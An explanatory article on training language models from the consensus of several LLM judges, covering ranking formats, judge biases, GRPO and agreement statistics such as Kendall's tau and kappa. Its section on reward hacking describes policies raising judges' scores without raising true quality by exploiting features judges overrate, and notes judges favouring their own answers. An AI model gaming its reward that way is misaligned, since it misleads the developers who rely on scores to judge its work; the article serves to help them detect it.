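# Training models on the consensus of several LLM judges: ranked labels, agreement between judges, and reward hacking

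## What a panel of judges is and how its verdicts train a model

An LLM judge, or simply a judge, is a language model used to grade text. Given a question, one or more answers, and instructions on what counts as good, it returns a verdict. Some judges are ordinary chat models working from a prompt, and others have been specially trained to grade. A panel is two or more judges that assess the same outputs, with a rule for merging their verdicts into one. Panels often mix models from different families, where a family is one developer's line of models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude.

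Many developers use judges to compare finished models and also train new models on the verdicts. Mistakes do more harm in training, where a wrong grade changes the model's behavior rather than just its place in a benchmark table. It therefore matters a good deal whether judges agree because an answer is good or only because the judges are alike.

### Scores, choices and rankings

Suppose a user wants to know why the sky is blue, in words a ten-year-old can follow, and there are four candidate answers, A to D. A judge can assess them in three ways, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls pointwise, pairwise and listwise.

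In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer and scores it. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge reasons step by step and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Answer A might get a 7. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, say B over A. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints an influential prompt of this kind from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge must write a short explanation, then a letter for the winner or a tie, and is instructed to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. In listwise judging, the judge sees all four answers and ranks them, for example B, D, A, C.

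A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise preferences, and a ranking of nine gives 36. But a ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than another. The ranking B, D, A, C is the same whether C is slightly dull or plainly false. Scores do show the size of the gaps, but a judge that sees one answer at a time has nothing to compare it with. Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, compared scoring with direct choice on answers that people had already labelled. They measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o reached 0.25 when it scored each answer in a separate conversation, 0.37 when it chose directly, and 0.38 when it scored all the answers together on the same ten-point scale. All six models they tested did worst when they scored each answer separately.

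### From one judge to several

Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. According to *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another, though LLM judges also favoured answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own outputs. By early 2024, a single call to GPT-4 was the usual way to grade a model's work.

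Asking the same judge again does little to correct its biases, because averaging many labels reduces noise but not bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. A judge from another developer may have different biases, and the hope behind a panel is that some of them cancel out.

In April 2024, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tested that hope in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They built a "panel of LLM evaluators" using three small models from different families: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model judged on its own. The team then combined the verdicts by vote if they were "correct" or "incorrect", and by averaging if they were scores from 1 to 5.

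Much of the panel's work was deciding whether a model had answered a question correctly, given a reference answer, which is closer to checking than to judging taste. On three question-answering datasets, the panel's agreement with human annotators, again measured by kappa, was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. On hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, the panel's ranking of the models was also closer to the public's than GPT-4's was. The panel's errors were more even across the models under test, whereas on one dataset each model that also served as a judge scored itself more generously, relative to the human annotators' marks, than the other judges did. Running all three small models cost a seventh to an eighth as much as running GPT-4.

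This result favored panels, but with caveats. Haiku alone slightly beat the panel on one of the three datasets. GPT-4 did poorly partly because of the prompt. On its worst dataset, telling it not to overthink raised its agreement from 0.63 to 0.73, which closed most of the gap. Verga and colleagues also used their panel only to evaluate models, not to train them.

Later comparisons are mixed. Arif and colleagues tested all 57 panels of two to six judges that can be formed from their six models. The best panel beat the best single judge on two datasets (0.43 against 0.39, and 0.43 against 0.41) and lost on the third (0.67 against 0.69). Picking the best of 57 panels after seeing the results overstates how well panels do, and the panel that came first on MT-Bench scored only 0.27 on another dataset. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) found that one strong judge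 did better than the full panel of seven at predicting human votes between chatbots and at scoring summaries, but that a full panel of five did better than the single judge on competition mathematics.

LLM judges make many of the same mistakes. By one measure in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes. The rule for combining verdicts also matters. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) showed that under standard polling, even one corrupted judge can bias the result without limit.

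### Three routes from verdict to model

When a rule has merged a panel's verdicts on an item, the result is a consensus label: one ranking, preference or score. The simplest thing to do with a pile of consensus labels is to train a model to reproduce them. Such a model is a learned scorer. It may be a reward model, which turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, or a reranker, which sorts search results, or a small judge. Its attraction is that one cheap call replaces several expensive ones. The usual way to train a reward model is to show it pairs with a known winner and loser and to minimise

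−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where r is the model's number for an answer and σ is a function that squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the winner's number pulls ahead of the loser's.

A developer can use a learned scorer directly, commonly for best-of-K selection (often written best-of-N). The developer draws K answers to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the model that wrote the answers. If the developer then fine-tunes that model on the selected answers, the method becomes rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful implementations drew 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

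How much best-of-K helps depends on the pool of candidates and on the selector. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write twelve solutions to each of 30 competition problems. The pool held a correct solution for 56.7% of the problems, which was the most any selector could reach. When a single model scored the candidates, it picked a correct one for 30.0% of the problems. Choosing the answer that models from several families agreed on reached the full 56.7%. This is encouraging for consensus, but Liu's "jurors" solved the problems themselves and never saw the candidates. They agreed on answers they had worked out separately rather than on grades, and this kind of agreement is available only where answers can match.

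Another route uses the learned scorer to train a second model, the policy, whose outputs the developer wants to improve. The policy writes answers, the scorer gives each one a reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward ones less likely, after which the cycle repeats. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) if the scorer was trained on human labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) if a model produced the labels. An early example of RLAIF is Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022, in which a model compared pairs of answers using a written list of principles.

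In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared training on an AI judge's labels with training on human labels. Their judge, the large version of Google's PaLM 2, compared each pair of answers twice, the second time in reverse order, and they averaged the results into a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a small PaLM 2 policy. Human raters preferred this policy's summaries to those of its starting point, a model already fine-tuned on example summaries, 71% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a policy trained on human labels to those of the same starting model 73% of the time, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. The study used only one judge, but a panel's verdicts can be used to train a model in the same way.

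The remaining method skips the reward model and has the judge or panel grade the policy's answers during training. Lee and colleagues also tried this, using a judge that gave a probability to every score from 1 to 10. The reward was the probability-weighted average score, rescaled to between −1 and 1. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained through a reward model with a judge of the same size. Grading answers this way requires many calls to the judge. If a policy writes eight answers per prompt, a panel of three has to produce 24 scores, or three listwise rankings, for each prompt.

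### GRPO

A popular algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward counts only in relation to the rest of its group. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) the quantity that drives learning, the advantage of answer i, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

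If four answers have rewards of 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the policy more likely to write answers like the best one and less likely to write answers like the worst, while the middle two add nothing directly to the update. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used groups of eight answers, found no benefit from the penalty, and got its best policies after 100 to 200 steps.

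GRPO compares each answer's reward with the mean for its group, so a judge that takes two points off every answer does no harm. If a judge gives every answer in the group the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) counts how often this happens. Averaging a panel's scores produces fewer ties, because three judges scoring from 1 to 5 can produce 13 different averages, while a single judge can give only five different scores.

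Finer scores don't always give better information, however. Rewards of 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9 give the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4, because the formula divides by the spread. A difference barely larger than the judge's noise therefore changes the policy as much as a real difference in quality. Lambert describes a variant that omits this division because dividing gives extra weight to prompts whose answers differ little in reward.

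### Reward hacking and overfitting

However the verdicts are used in training, the judges' score is a proxy for true quality, which is what the judges are supposed to measure. People can know true quality only through outside evidence, such as an answer key, an automatic checker or careful human labels. Reward hacking means raising the judges' score without raising true quality. It can happen without any intention on the policy's part, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including any kind of answer that a judge overrates.

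This is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a learned scorer picks up peculiarities of its training examples and fails on new ones. Lambert gives an example from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. People ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs that share one prompt. Shuffling those pairs into the data as if they were unrelated made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI kept all the pairs from each prompt together and averaged over them. A developer can detect overfitting by testing the scorer on examples held back from training.

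A scorer that passes that test can still be hacked. For example, a scorer might get 95 of 100 held-back pairs right, with its few mistakes all involving a rare feature that it overrates. This hardly matters on ordinary answers. But when a policy is trained against the scorer, answers with the feature earn high rewards and become more common, until most of the answers being scored are the kind it gets wrong. More labels on ordinary answers would help an overfitted scorer but would do little to fix this problem. A judge that grades live from a prompt has no consensus labels to overfit, but a policy can still hack it.

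Lee and colleagues describe a further problem related to both. A reward model learns from the initial policy's answers, so it goes "stale" as the policy changes and its answers become less like the original ones. Stale scores can be too high or too low, whereas in reward hacking, training has selected for the errors that raise the score. Live grading with an off-the-shelf judge avoids staleness, because the judge never learned from the old answers, but it doesn't remove the judge's own blind spots.

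Best-of-K does a mild version of the same thing. The highest of K scores tends to go to an answer that is good, overrated by the scorer, or both. If true quality and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, on average half of the winner's lead in score over a typical answer is error.

A rising reward curve looks the same whether the policy is improving or hacking the reward, so a developer needs a second measurement. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* used either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge during training, then graded the finished policies with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that took no part in training. This catches tricks that work only on the training judge. It would miss a trick that works on both judges, and the two GPT-OSS models come from the same family.

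## Choosing the judges and collecting their rankings

Before collecting labels, a developer has to decide which models will judge, whether they will score, compare or rank the items, and how many will judge each one. These choices determine which errors can reach the consensus label. If every judge overrates bullet points, the consensus will too, whatever rule combines their verdicts.

### What judges overrate

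*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured the biases of five judges from four providers, using pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In the style pairs, one answer used markdown, such as headings and bullet points, and the other gave the same content in plain prose. In the length pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the formatted or padded answer, minus the share in which it picked the other, so a judge with no preference scores 0.

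| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Agreement with people, plain prompt | Agreement with people, combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. The check was small, but it suggests that the judges' preference goes well beyond any real gain in readability. Length bias differed in direction, with Llama favoring padded answers and Claude mildly disfavoring them. All five judges picked a complete answer over a cut-off one at least 88% of the time.

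Length bias averages about 0.18 across the five judges, less than half of Llama's, because the judges' length biases differ in sign and partly cancel. Style bias still averages 0.53 because all five judges are biased in the same direction.

Soumik found almost no position bias, at most 0.04 for any judge, but tested for it by showing each judge the same text twice. A judge that recognizes identical texts will call a tie even if order affects its choice between different ones. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) gave judges from four older open-weight families pairs of different answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, with a range from 42.1% for Qwen 2.5 to 78.8% for Gemma 2.

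Inconsistency alone can't explain a conflict rate above half. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, the two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. If it ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, they conflict with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate fits a q of about 0.88. Newer judges are probably more consistent, but a developer can easily check by swapping the order on a sample of real pairs. Storing the order each judge saw is also useful, because *OSCAR* (2026) shows that a statistical model that leaves out position will underestimate how well a position-biased judge can tell good answers from bad.

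Soumik compared nine prompting and voting strategies, including a plain baseline. The combined strategy in the table did best on MT-Bench. The judge reasons step by step, scores five criteria and gives a verdict, once for each order of the two answers, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. This strategy made Gemini 2.5 Flash the best judge in the study, at about a tenth of a cent per verdict, but had no measurable effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

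Results were different on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. With a plain prompt, judging each pair in both orders cut GPT-4o's agreement with the labels from 73.4% to 62.3%, because conflicting verdicts were counted as ties, which are always wrong on this benchmark. Step-by-step reasoning without the swap raised Claude's agreement from 74.0% to 87.0%. GPT-4o's drop in agreement overstates the harm that false ties do in training, because a learned scorer gets no information from a tied pair, whereas a wrong winner trains it to prefer the worse answer.

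None of the strategies reduced length bias in every judge. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's style bias only from 0.76 to 0.60, so stripping the formatting before judging is probably better, as Soumik also recommends.

### Whether judges favor their own family

A judge may put its own model's answers first because they are the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the judges as a group also put Opus first. To separate preference from quality, they had eight models from four families answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Self-preference for an answer is

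(mean rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the judge that wrote it).

The answer is the same in both terms, so its quality cancels out. All eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The preference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 0.09 places weaker when the authors' names were revealed, so hiding them didn't reduce it. Judges also ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show that family has a separate effect.

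Awuni and colleagues isolated the effect of model family, because none of their judges graded its own text. They compared the support a candidate got from the judge of its own family with the support it got from the other three. In all four families, the same-family judge gave more support, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families, and adjusting for predictability shrank the estimated family effect by 61%. Some family effect remained, and the link with predictability is only a correlation.

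Other studies found less bias by judges toward their own model families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favored their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was biased against its own by 2.8 points. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant bias for any of three families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports no strong pattern of such bias among the frontier models that graded it.

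A judge's preference for its own answers can appear in its rankings but not in its raw scores. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. This difference might explain the *CAREBench* result, but not the one in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, which put the scores on a common scale first. Own-family preference is common, but it varies enough that a developer should measure it for the judges on the panel.

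How much a judge's bias toward its own model family matters depends on where the answers come from. If several models wrote them, a panel with a judge from one writer's family can change the winner, as happened in 18.5% of Awuni and colleagues' comparisons, relative to a panel balanced across families. If one policy wrote all the answers, a fixed bonus for its family raises all their scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. A preference for predictable text would still affect the ranking, because some of the policy's answers will be more predictable than others.

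### Scores, pairs or lists

Scoring answers one at a time is a poor source of rankings because the scores are noisy and often tied. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges score the same answers ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. Choosing the top-scored answer of four achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice.

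Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the judge captured 61.2% of the possible improvement, up from 21.1%. When the scores had tied but the reference labels had not, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. So the scoring format had produced ties between answers that GPT-5 could often tell apart. The advantage of direct comparison was less consistent in tests that required choosing among four answers on a limited budget.

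Pairwise comparisons have a weakness that is more serious in training. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave answers features that judges like but that have nothing to do with quality. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, against 9% of preferences based on scores. Scores may hold up better because they are coarse, and a change that decides a close comparison may be too small to move a score to the next value. A policy can learn to add these features during training, so pairwise comparisons may be easier to exploit even though they make finer distinctions.

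Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ten answers to each problem. The verdicts contained a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in 64% of the programming problems and 38% of the mathematics problems. These figures make the verdicts sound more inconsistent than they are, because ten answers contain 120 groups of three and a cycle in any one of them is enough for the problem to count. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), the comparisons that contribute most to measures of inconsistency are often those that matter least for recovering the right ranking, because the items are so close. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave the two orders of a pair to different annotators and found that people are inconsistent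 too.

A single ranked list can't contain a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), but it can look consistent even when the judge's preferences aren't. Hu and colleagues had Qwen2-72B select the best of ten answers, using either a single list or pairwise comparisons. Across five benchmarks, the list averaged 52.2 and pairwise comparisons averaged 53.1, or 55.0 after an algorithm removed the cycles. Pairwise comparisons did better, but the gain was small for the extra computation.

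The number of pairwise calls grows quickly with the number of answers. Ten answers make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Judging each pair in both orders takes 90 calls per judge, or 360 for a panel of four. If each judge instead ranks all ten answers in one call, the panel needs only four calls. Listwise prompts are longer, so a fairer comparison also counts how many answers the judges have to read.

| Method, for ten answers | Calls per judge | Calls for four judges | Answers read by four judges |
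|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| All pairs, both orders | 90 | 360 | 720 |
| One list | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| One list in five shuffled orders | 5 | 20 | 200 |

Sorting reduces the number of pairs to compare. A merge sort of ten answers needs at most 25 comparisons, or 50 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. In Hu and colleagues' tests, it scored slightly higher than comparing every pair (53.7 against 53.1). But a sort relies on each verdict and doesn't check for cycles. For most panels, it seems a better use of calls to have judges rank lists shown in several orders, and to compare pairs only for close calls at the top.

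### Long lists and shuffled orders

The main problem with lists is that the input order affects the output order. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that reorder search results 20 at a time. Passages near the end of the input were less likely to move to the top. They suggest this happens because attention tends to favor early text and because the relevant passages in the training data mostly came early.

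A search engine's own order hides this bias because it usually puts good passages first, and the model tends to leave them there. When Qiao and colleagues shuffled the input, the average score of one popular reranker fell from 51.6 to 49.8 on a 100-point measure that rewards placing relevant passages near the top. Their own model, trained on evenly mixed positions, fell only from 52.4 to 52.0. Judges also sometimes leave items out of a long list. A common fix is to append the missing items in their input order, which may reintroduce the bias. For training labels, it is safer to reject the incomplete list and ask the judge again.

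The standard remedy dates from Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*. They shuffled the list, repeated the call several times, and took the ranking closest to all the results. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, tested whether shuffling helps or only repetition does. Their judges picked the most factual of four answers to each of 300 prompts. GPT-5.4 was right 86.0% of the time with one call, 86.7% with three calls in the same order, and 89.3% with three in different orders. Seven orders brought no further gain for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved more slowly, from 86.3% with one call to 87.0% with three orders and 88.0% with seven.

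Lists of ten or twenty answers probably need to be shown in more orders than lists of four. Rotating a shuffled list spreads the answers across positions more evenly than reshuffling it each time. For example, shuffling ten answers once and then moving the first two to the end four times gives five orders, and each answer appears once in each fifth of the list.

Even when the order of the answers is controlled, a judge's full ranking is less reliable than its choice of the best answer. Ansari and colleagues had the same judges rank the same eight answers with and without a list of criteria. The two rankings had the same winner 87.1% of the time and agreed on 91.5% of pairs, but they matched exactly only 16.1% of the time. A developer who trains on complete rankings is therefore also training on many nearly random orderings of the middle answers.

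### How many judges to call

Because a larger panel costs more and sometimes does worse than one strong judge, Zhu and colleagues propose choosing judges with a small audit set, meaning a sample of items with trusted labels. Let R(S) be the average squared error when predicting the true label from the verdicts of panel S. The value of adding judge j is

g(j | S) = R(S) − R(S with j added).

The procedure starts with no judges and repeatedly adds the one that most reduces the error, stopping when no remaining judge would reduce it by more than a threshold, usually 0.005. It measures these reductions on items not used to fit the predictions. A judge that adds nothing to the current panel is a "copy", even if it is accurate on its own. A "complement" helps on items of all kinds. A "specialist" helps only on a recognizable kind of item, and the developer runs it only on those items.

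On LLMBar, the best single judge was right 68.2% of the time, and all seven together were right 66.9% of the time. The selected judges reached 73.3% with an average of 3.5 calls per item, and a stricter threshold raised this to 74.4% with two calls. On chatbot votes and summaries, the procedure stopped after one judge. On hard mathematics, it used fewer calls than the full panel of five but was less accurate, getting 92.0% with 1.7 calls against the panel's 93.1%.

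Zhu and colleagues also added four exact copies of one judge to the pool, and the selected panels did not change. But a method that called every judge and weighted each by its estimated reliability counted the repeated votes as independent support, so its squared error on LLMBar rose from 0.206 to 0.286. Real panels can contain near-copies under different names. For example, this pool included both Llama 3.1 8B and Atla Selene Mini, which is a version of it.

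The method depends on its labels, and when Zhu and colleagues split the data in ten different ways, even the most frequent pairings of a specialist with a type of item appeared in only five or six of the splits. A developer with a small audit set therefore shouldn't rely much on one assignment. Extra judges are more practical when the panel labels a dataset once than when it grades live. In either case, it helps to leave one capable judge off the panel and use it to test the trained model.

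### Four rankings of five answers

Suppose a developer chooses four judges from different model families, J1 to J4. Each judge ranks the same five answers, A to E, several times, with the answers shuffled each time. The developer then merges each judge's lists into one ranking for that judge.

| Judge | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | A | B | C | D | E |
| J2 | A | C | B | D | E |
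| J3 | B | A | C | E | D |
| J4 | A | B | D | C | E |

The five answers form ten pairs, and all the judges agree on six of them. On each of the other four (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E), one judge disagrees with the rest. For example, only J3 ranks B above A. If A is well formatted but contains a false claim, J3 may be the only judge that detected it, but the table would look the same if J3 had made a mistake.

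## Measuring how far the judges agree

Unanimity on six pairs out of ten is more notable in a large panel than in a small one. Two judges guessing at random would agree on half of all pairs, but four would be unanimous on only one pair in eight. Agreement statistics help to allow for chance, but each suits a particular kind of verdict, and a poor choice can make a panel look much better or worse than it is.

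### Rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs).

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and random rankings average 0. J1 and J2 agree on the order of nine of the ten pairs and disagree only about B and C, so their tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

Spearman's correlation depends on how far apart two judges place each answer. If d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers, then

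ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

J1 and J2 differ by one rank on each of B and C, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

| Judges | Pairs in opposite orders | Kendall's tau | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 and J2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| J1 and J3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| J1 and J4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| J2 and J3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| J2 and J4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| J3 and J4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

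J1 and J3 order two pairs differently, as do J2 and J4, but Spearman's correlation is lower for J2 and J4 because they place C two ranks apart. Spearman's formula squares the differences in rank, so one large difference counts for more than several small ones with the same total. Tau is easier to interpret. A mean tau of 0.60 means that two judges from this panel agree on 80% of pairs on average. The same rankings have a mean Spearman correlation of 0.75, so a panel with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 doesn't necessarily agree more than one with a tau of 0.60.

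Neither statistic gives extra weight to the top of the list. J3 reverses A and B, and also D and E. Both reversals count equally, although only the reversal of A and B matters to a developer who keeps just the best answer. Only three of the six judge pairs above have the same winner, so how often judges agree on the winner is worth reporting alongside tau.

Kendall's W covers the whole panel at once. Adding up the four ranks of each answer gives 5 for A, 8 for B, 12 for C, 16 for D and 19 for E. If the judges were guessing, these sums would bunch around their mean of 12, and the more the judges agree, the further the sums spread. With m judges, and R_i as the rank sum of answer i,

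W = 12 Σ(R_i − mean of R)² / (m²(n³ − n)).

The squared deviations are 49, 16, 0, 16 and 49, which add up to 130. Perfect agreement would give 160, so W = 130/160 = 0.81.

Random rankings don't give a W of 0. As *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, points out, the expected value for m random rankings is 1/m. A W of 0.51 is therefore about what two guessing judges would get, but twice what four would. The same source gives a conversion that removes this problem:

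mean Spearman = (mW − 1) / (m − 1).

Here that is (3.25 − 1)/3 = 0.75, which matches the table. Four random rankings of five answers would reach a W of 0.81 less than 1% of the time, so these judges are clearly responding to something in common, though it need not be quality. Four judges that sorted answers by length would have a W of 1. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) similarly warns that concordance doesn't measure whether the raters agree on anything interesting.

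### Categories and scores

For verdicts such as "correct" and "incorrect", the usual statistic for two judges is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned its verdicts at random but in the same proportions.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high. Suppose two judges compare a new policy's answers with an old policy's on 100 prompts. Both prefer the new policy on 85 prompts, both prefer the old one on 5, and they disagree on 10, with each judge preferring the new policy on 5 of those. Each judge picks the new policy 90 times, so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44. If the 90 agreements had been split evenly between the two policies, kappa would have been 0.80. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to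 data-quality metrics for medical AI, therefore recommends reading kappa together with the distribution of categories.

The low kappa of 0.44 is informative, because a judge that always picked the new policy would agree with either of these two 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0. But kappa also depends on how the developer labels the verdicts. If the labels are "left answer" and "right answer", and the new policy's answer appears on each side half the time, the same verdicts give a kappa of about 0.80. The 0.44 measures whether the judges agree on the exceptions to the new policy's general lead, while the 0.80 measures whether they agree more than coin flips would. When one policy wrote both answers, there is no general lead to allow for, and the natural labels are left and right, with the answers in random order.

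Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. Its p_o is the share of judge pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. The chance term p_e is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all votes. In the four rankings, every judge pair agrees on the six unanimous pairs of answers and half of the judge pairs agree on each of the other four, so p_o is 0.8. If the labels are "alphabetically earlier answer wins" and "later answer wins", 36 of the 40 votes go to the earlier answer, so p_e is 0.82 and kappa is −0.11. This would mean that the judges agreed less often than expected by chance. Listing half of the pairs the other way round lowers p_e to 0.5 and raises kappa to 0.60, the same as the mean tau. For rankings, it is simpler to use tau or W.

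According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Fleiss' kappa is unsuitable when ratings are missing or the categories have an order, and Krippendorff's alpha is a better choice. Both conditions are common with LLM judges, which often score from 1 to 5 and sometimes return an unusable verdict. The formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between two verdicts on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two verdicts in the dataset. The developer chooses how to measure disagreement. For categories it can be 0 or 1, and for scores it can be the squared difference. Alpha uses only the verdicts that exist, so gaps do no harm beyond the lost data. If the ranks in the example count as scores, D_o is 1.00, D_e is 4.21 and α is 0.76.

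A judge that is consistently harsher than the others lowers alpha but not correlation, so *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, recommends interpreting correlation and agreement separately. If a developer turns each judge's scores into a ranking, this harshness has no effect and a rank correlation is enough. If the developer averages raw scores and some judges skip some answers, a harsh judge lowers the average only for the answers it scored, and a low alpha is a useful warning.

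### Agreement about prompts and agreement about answers

Even a suitable statistic can mislead if the developer calculates it over all prompts at once. Suppose people score two answers to an easy question 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard question 3 and 2. A judge scores the same four answers 8, 9, 2 and 3. The correlation over all four is 0.95, but the judge gives the worse answer to each question the higher score. The correlation is high because the judge's scores reflect which question got better answers, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

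Landesberg measured this effect in the best-of-4 test of GPT-5 on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Over all answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. After subtracting each prompt's average from its scores, the correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation splits exactly into two parts:

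r_overall = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19).

With r_within at 0.27, the last term is about 0.06, so only that much of the 0.47 comes from telling apart answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

Landesberg ran the same test on five other judges, with about 500 prompts each. "Share of possible gain" is the fraction of the improvement from random to perfect selection that the judge achieved.

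| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

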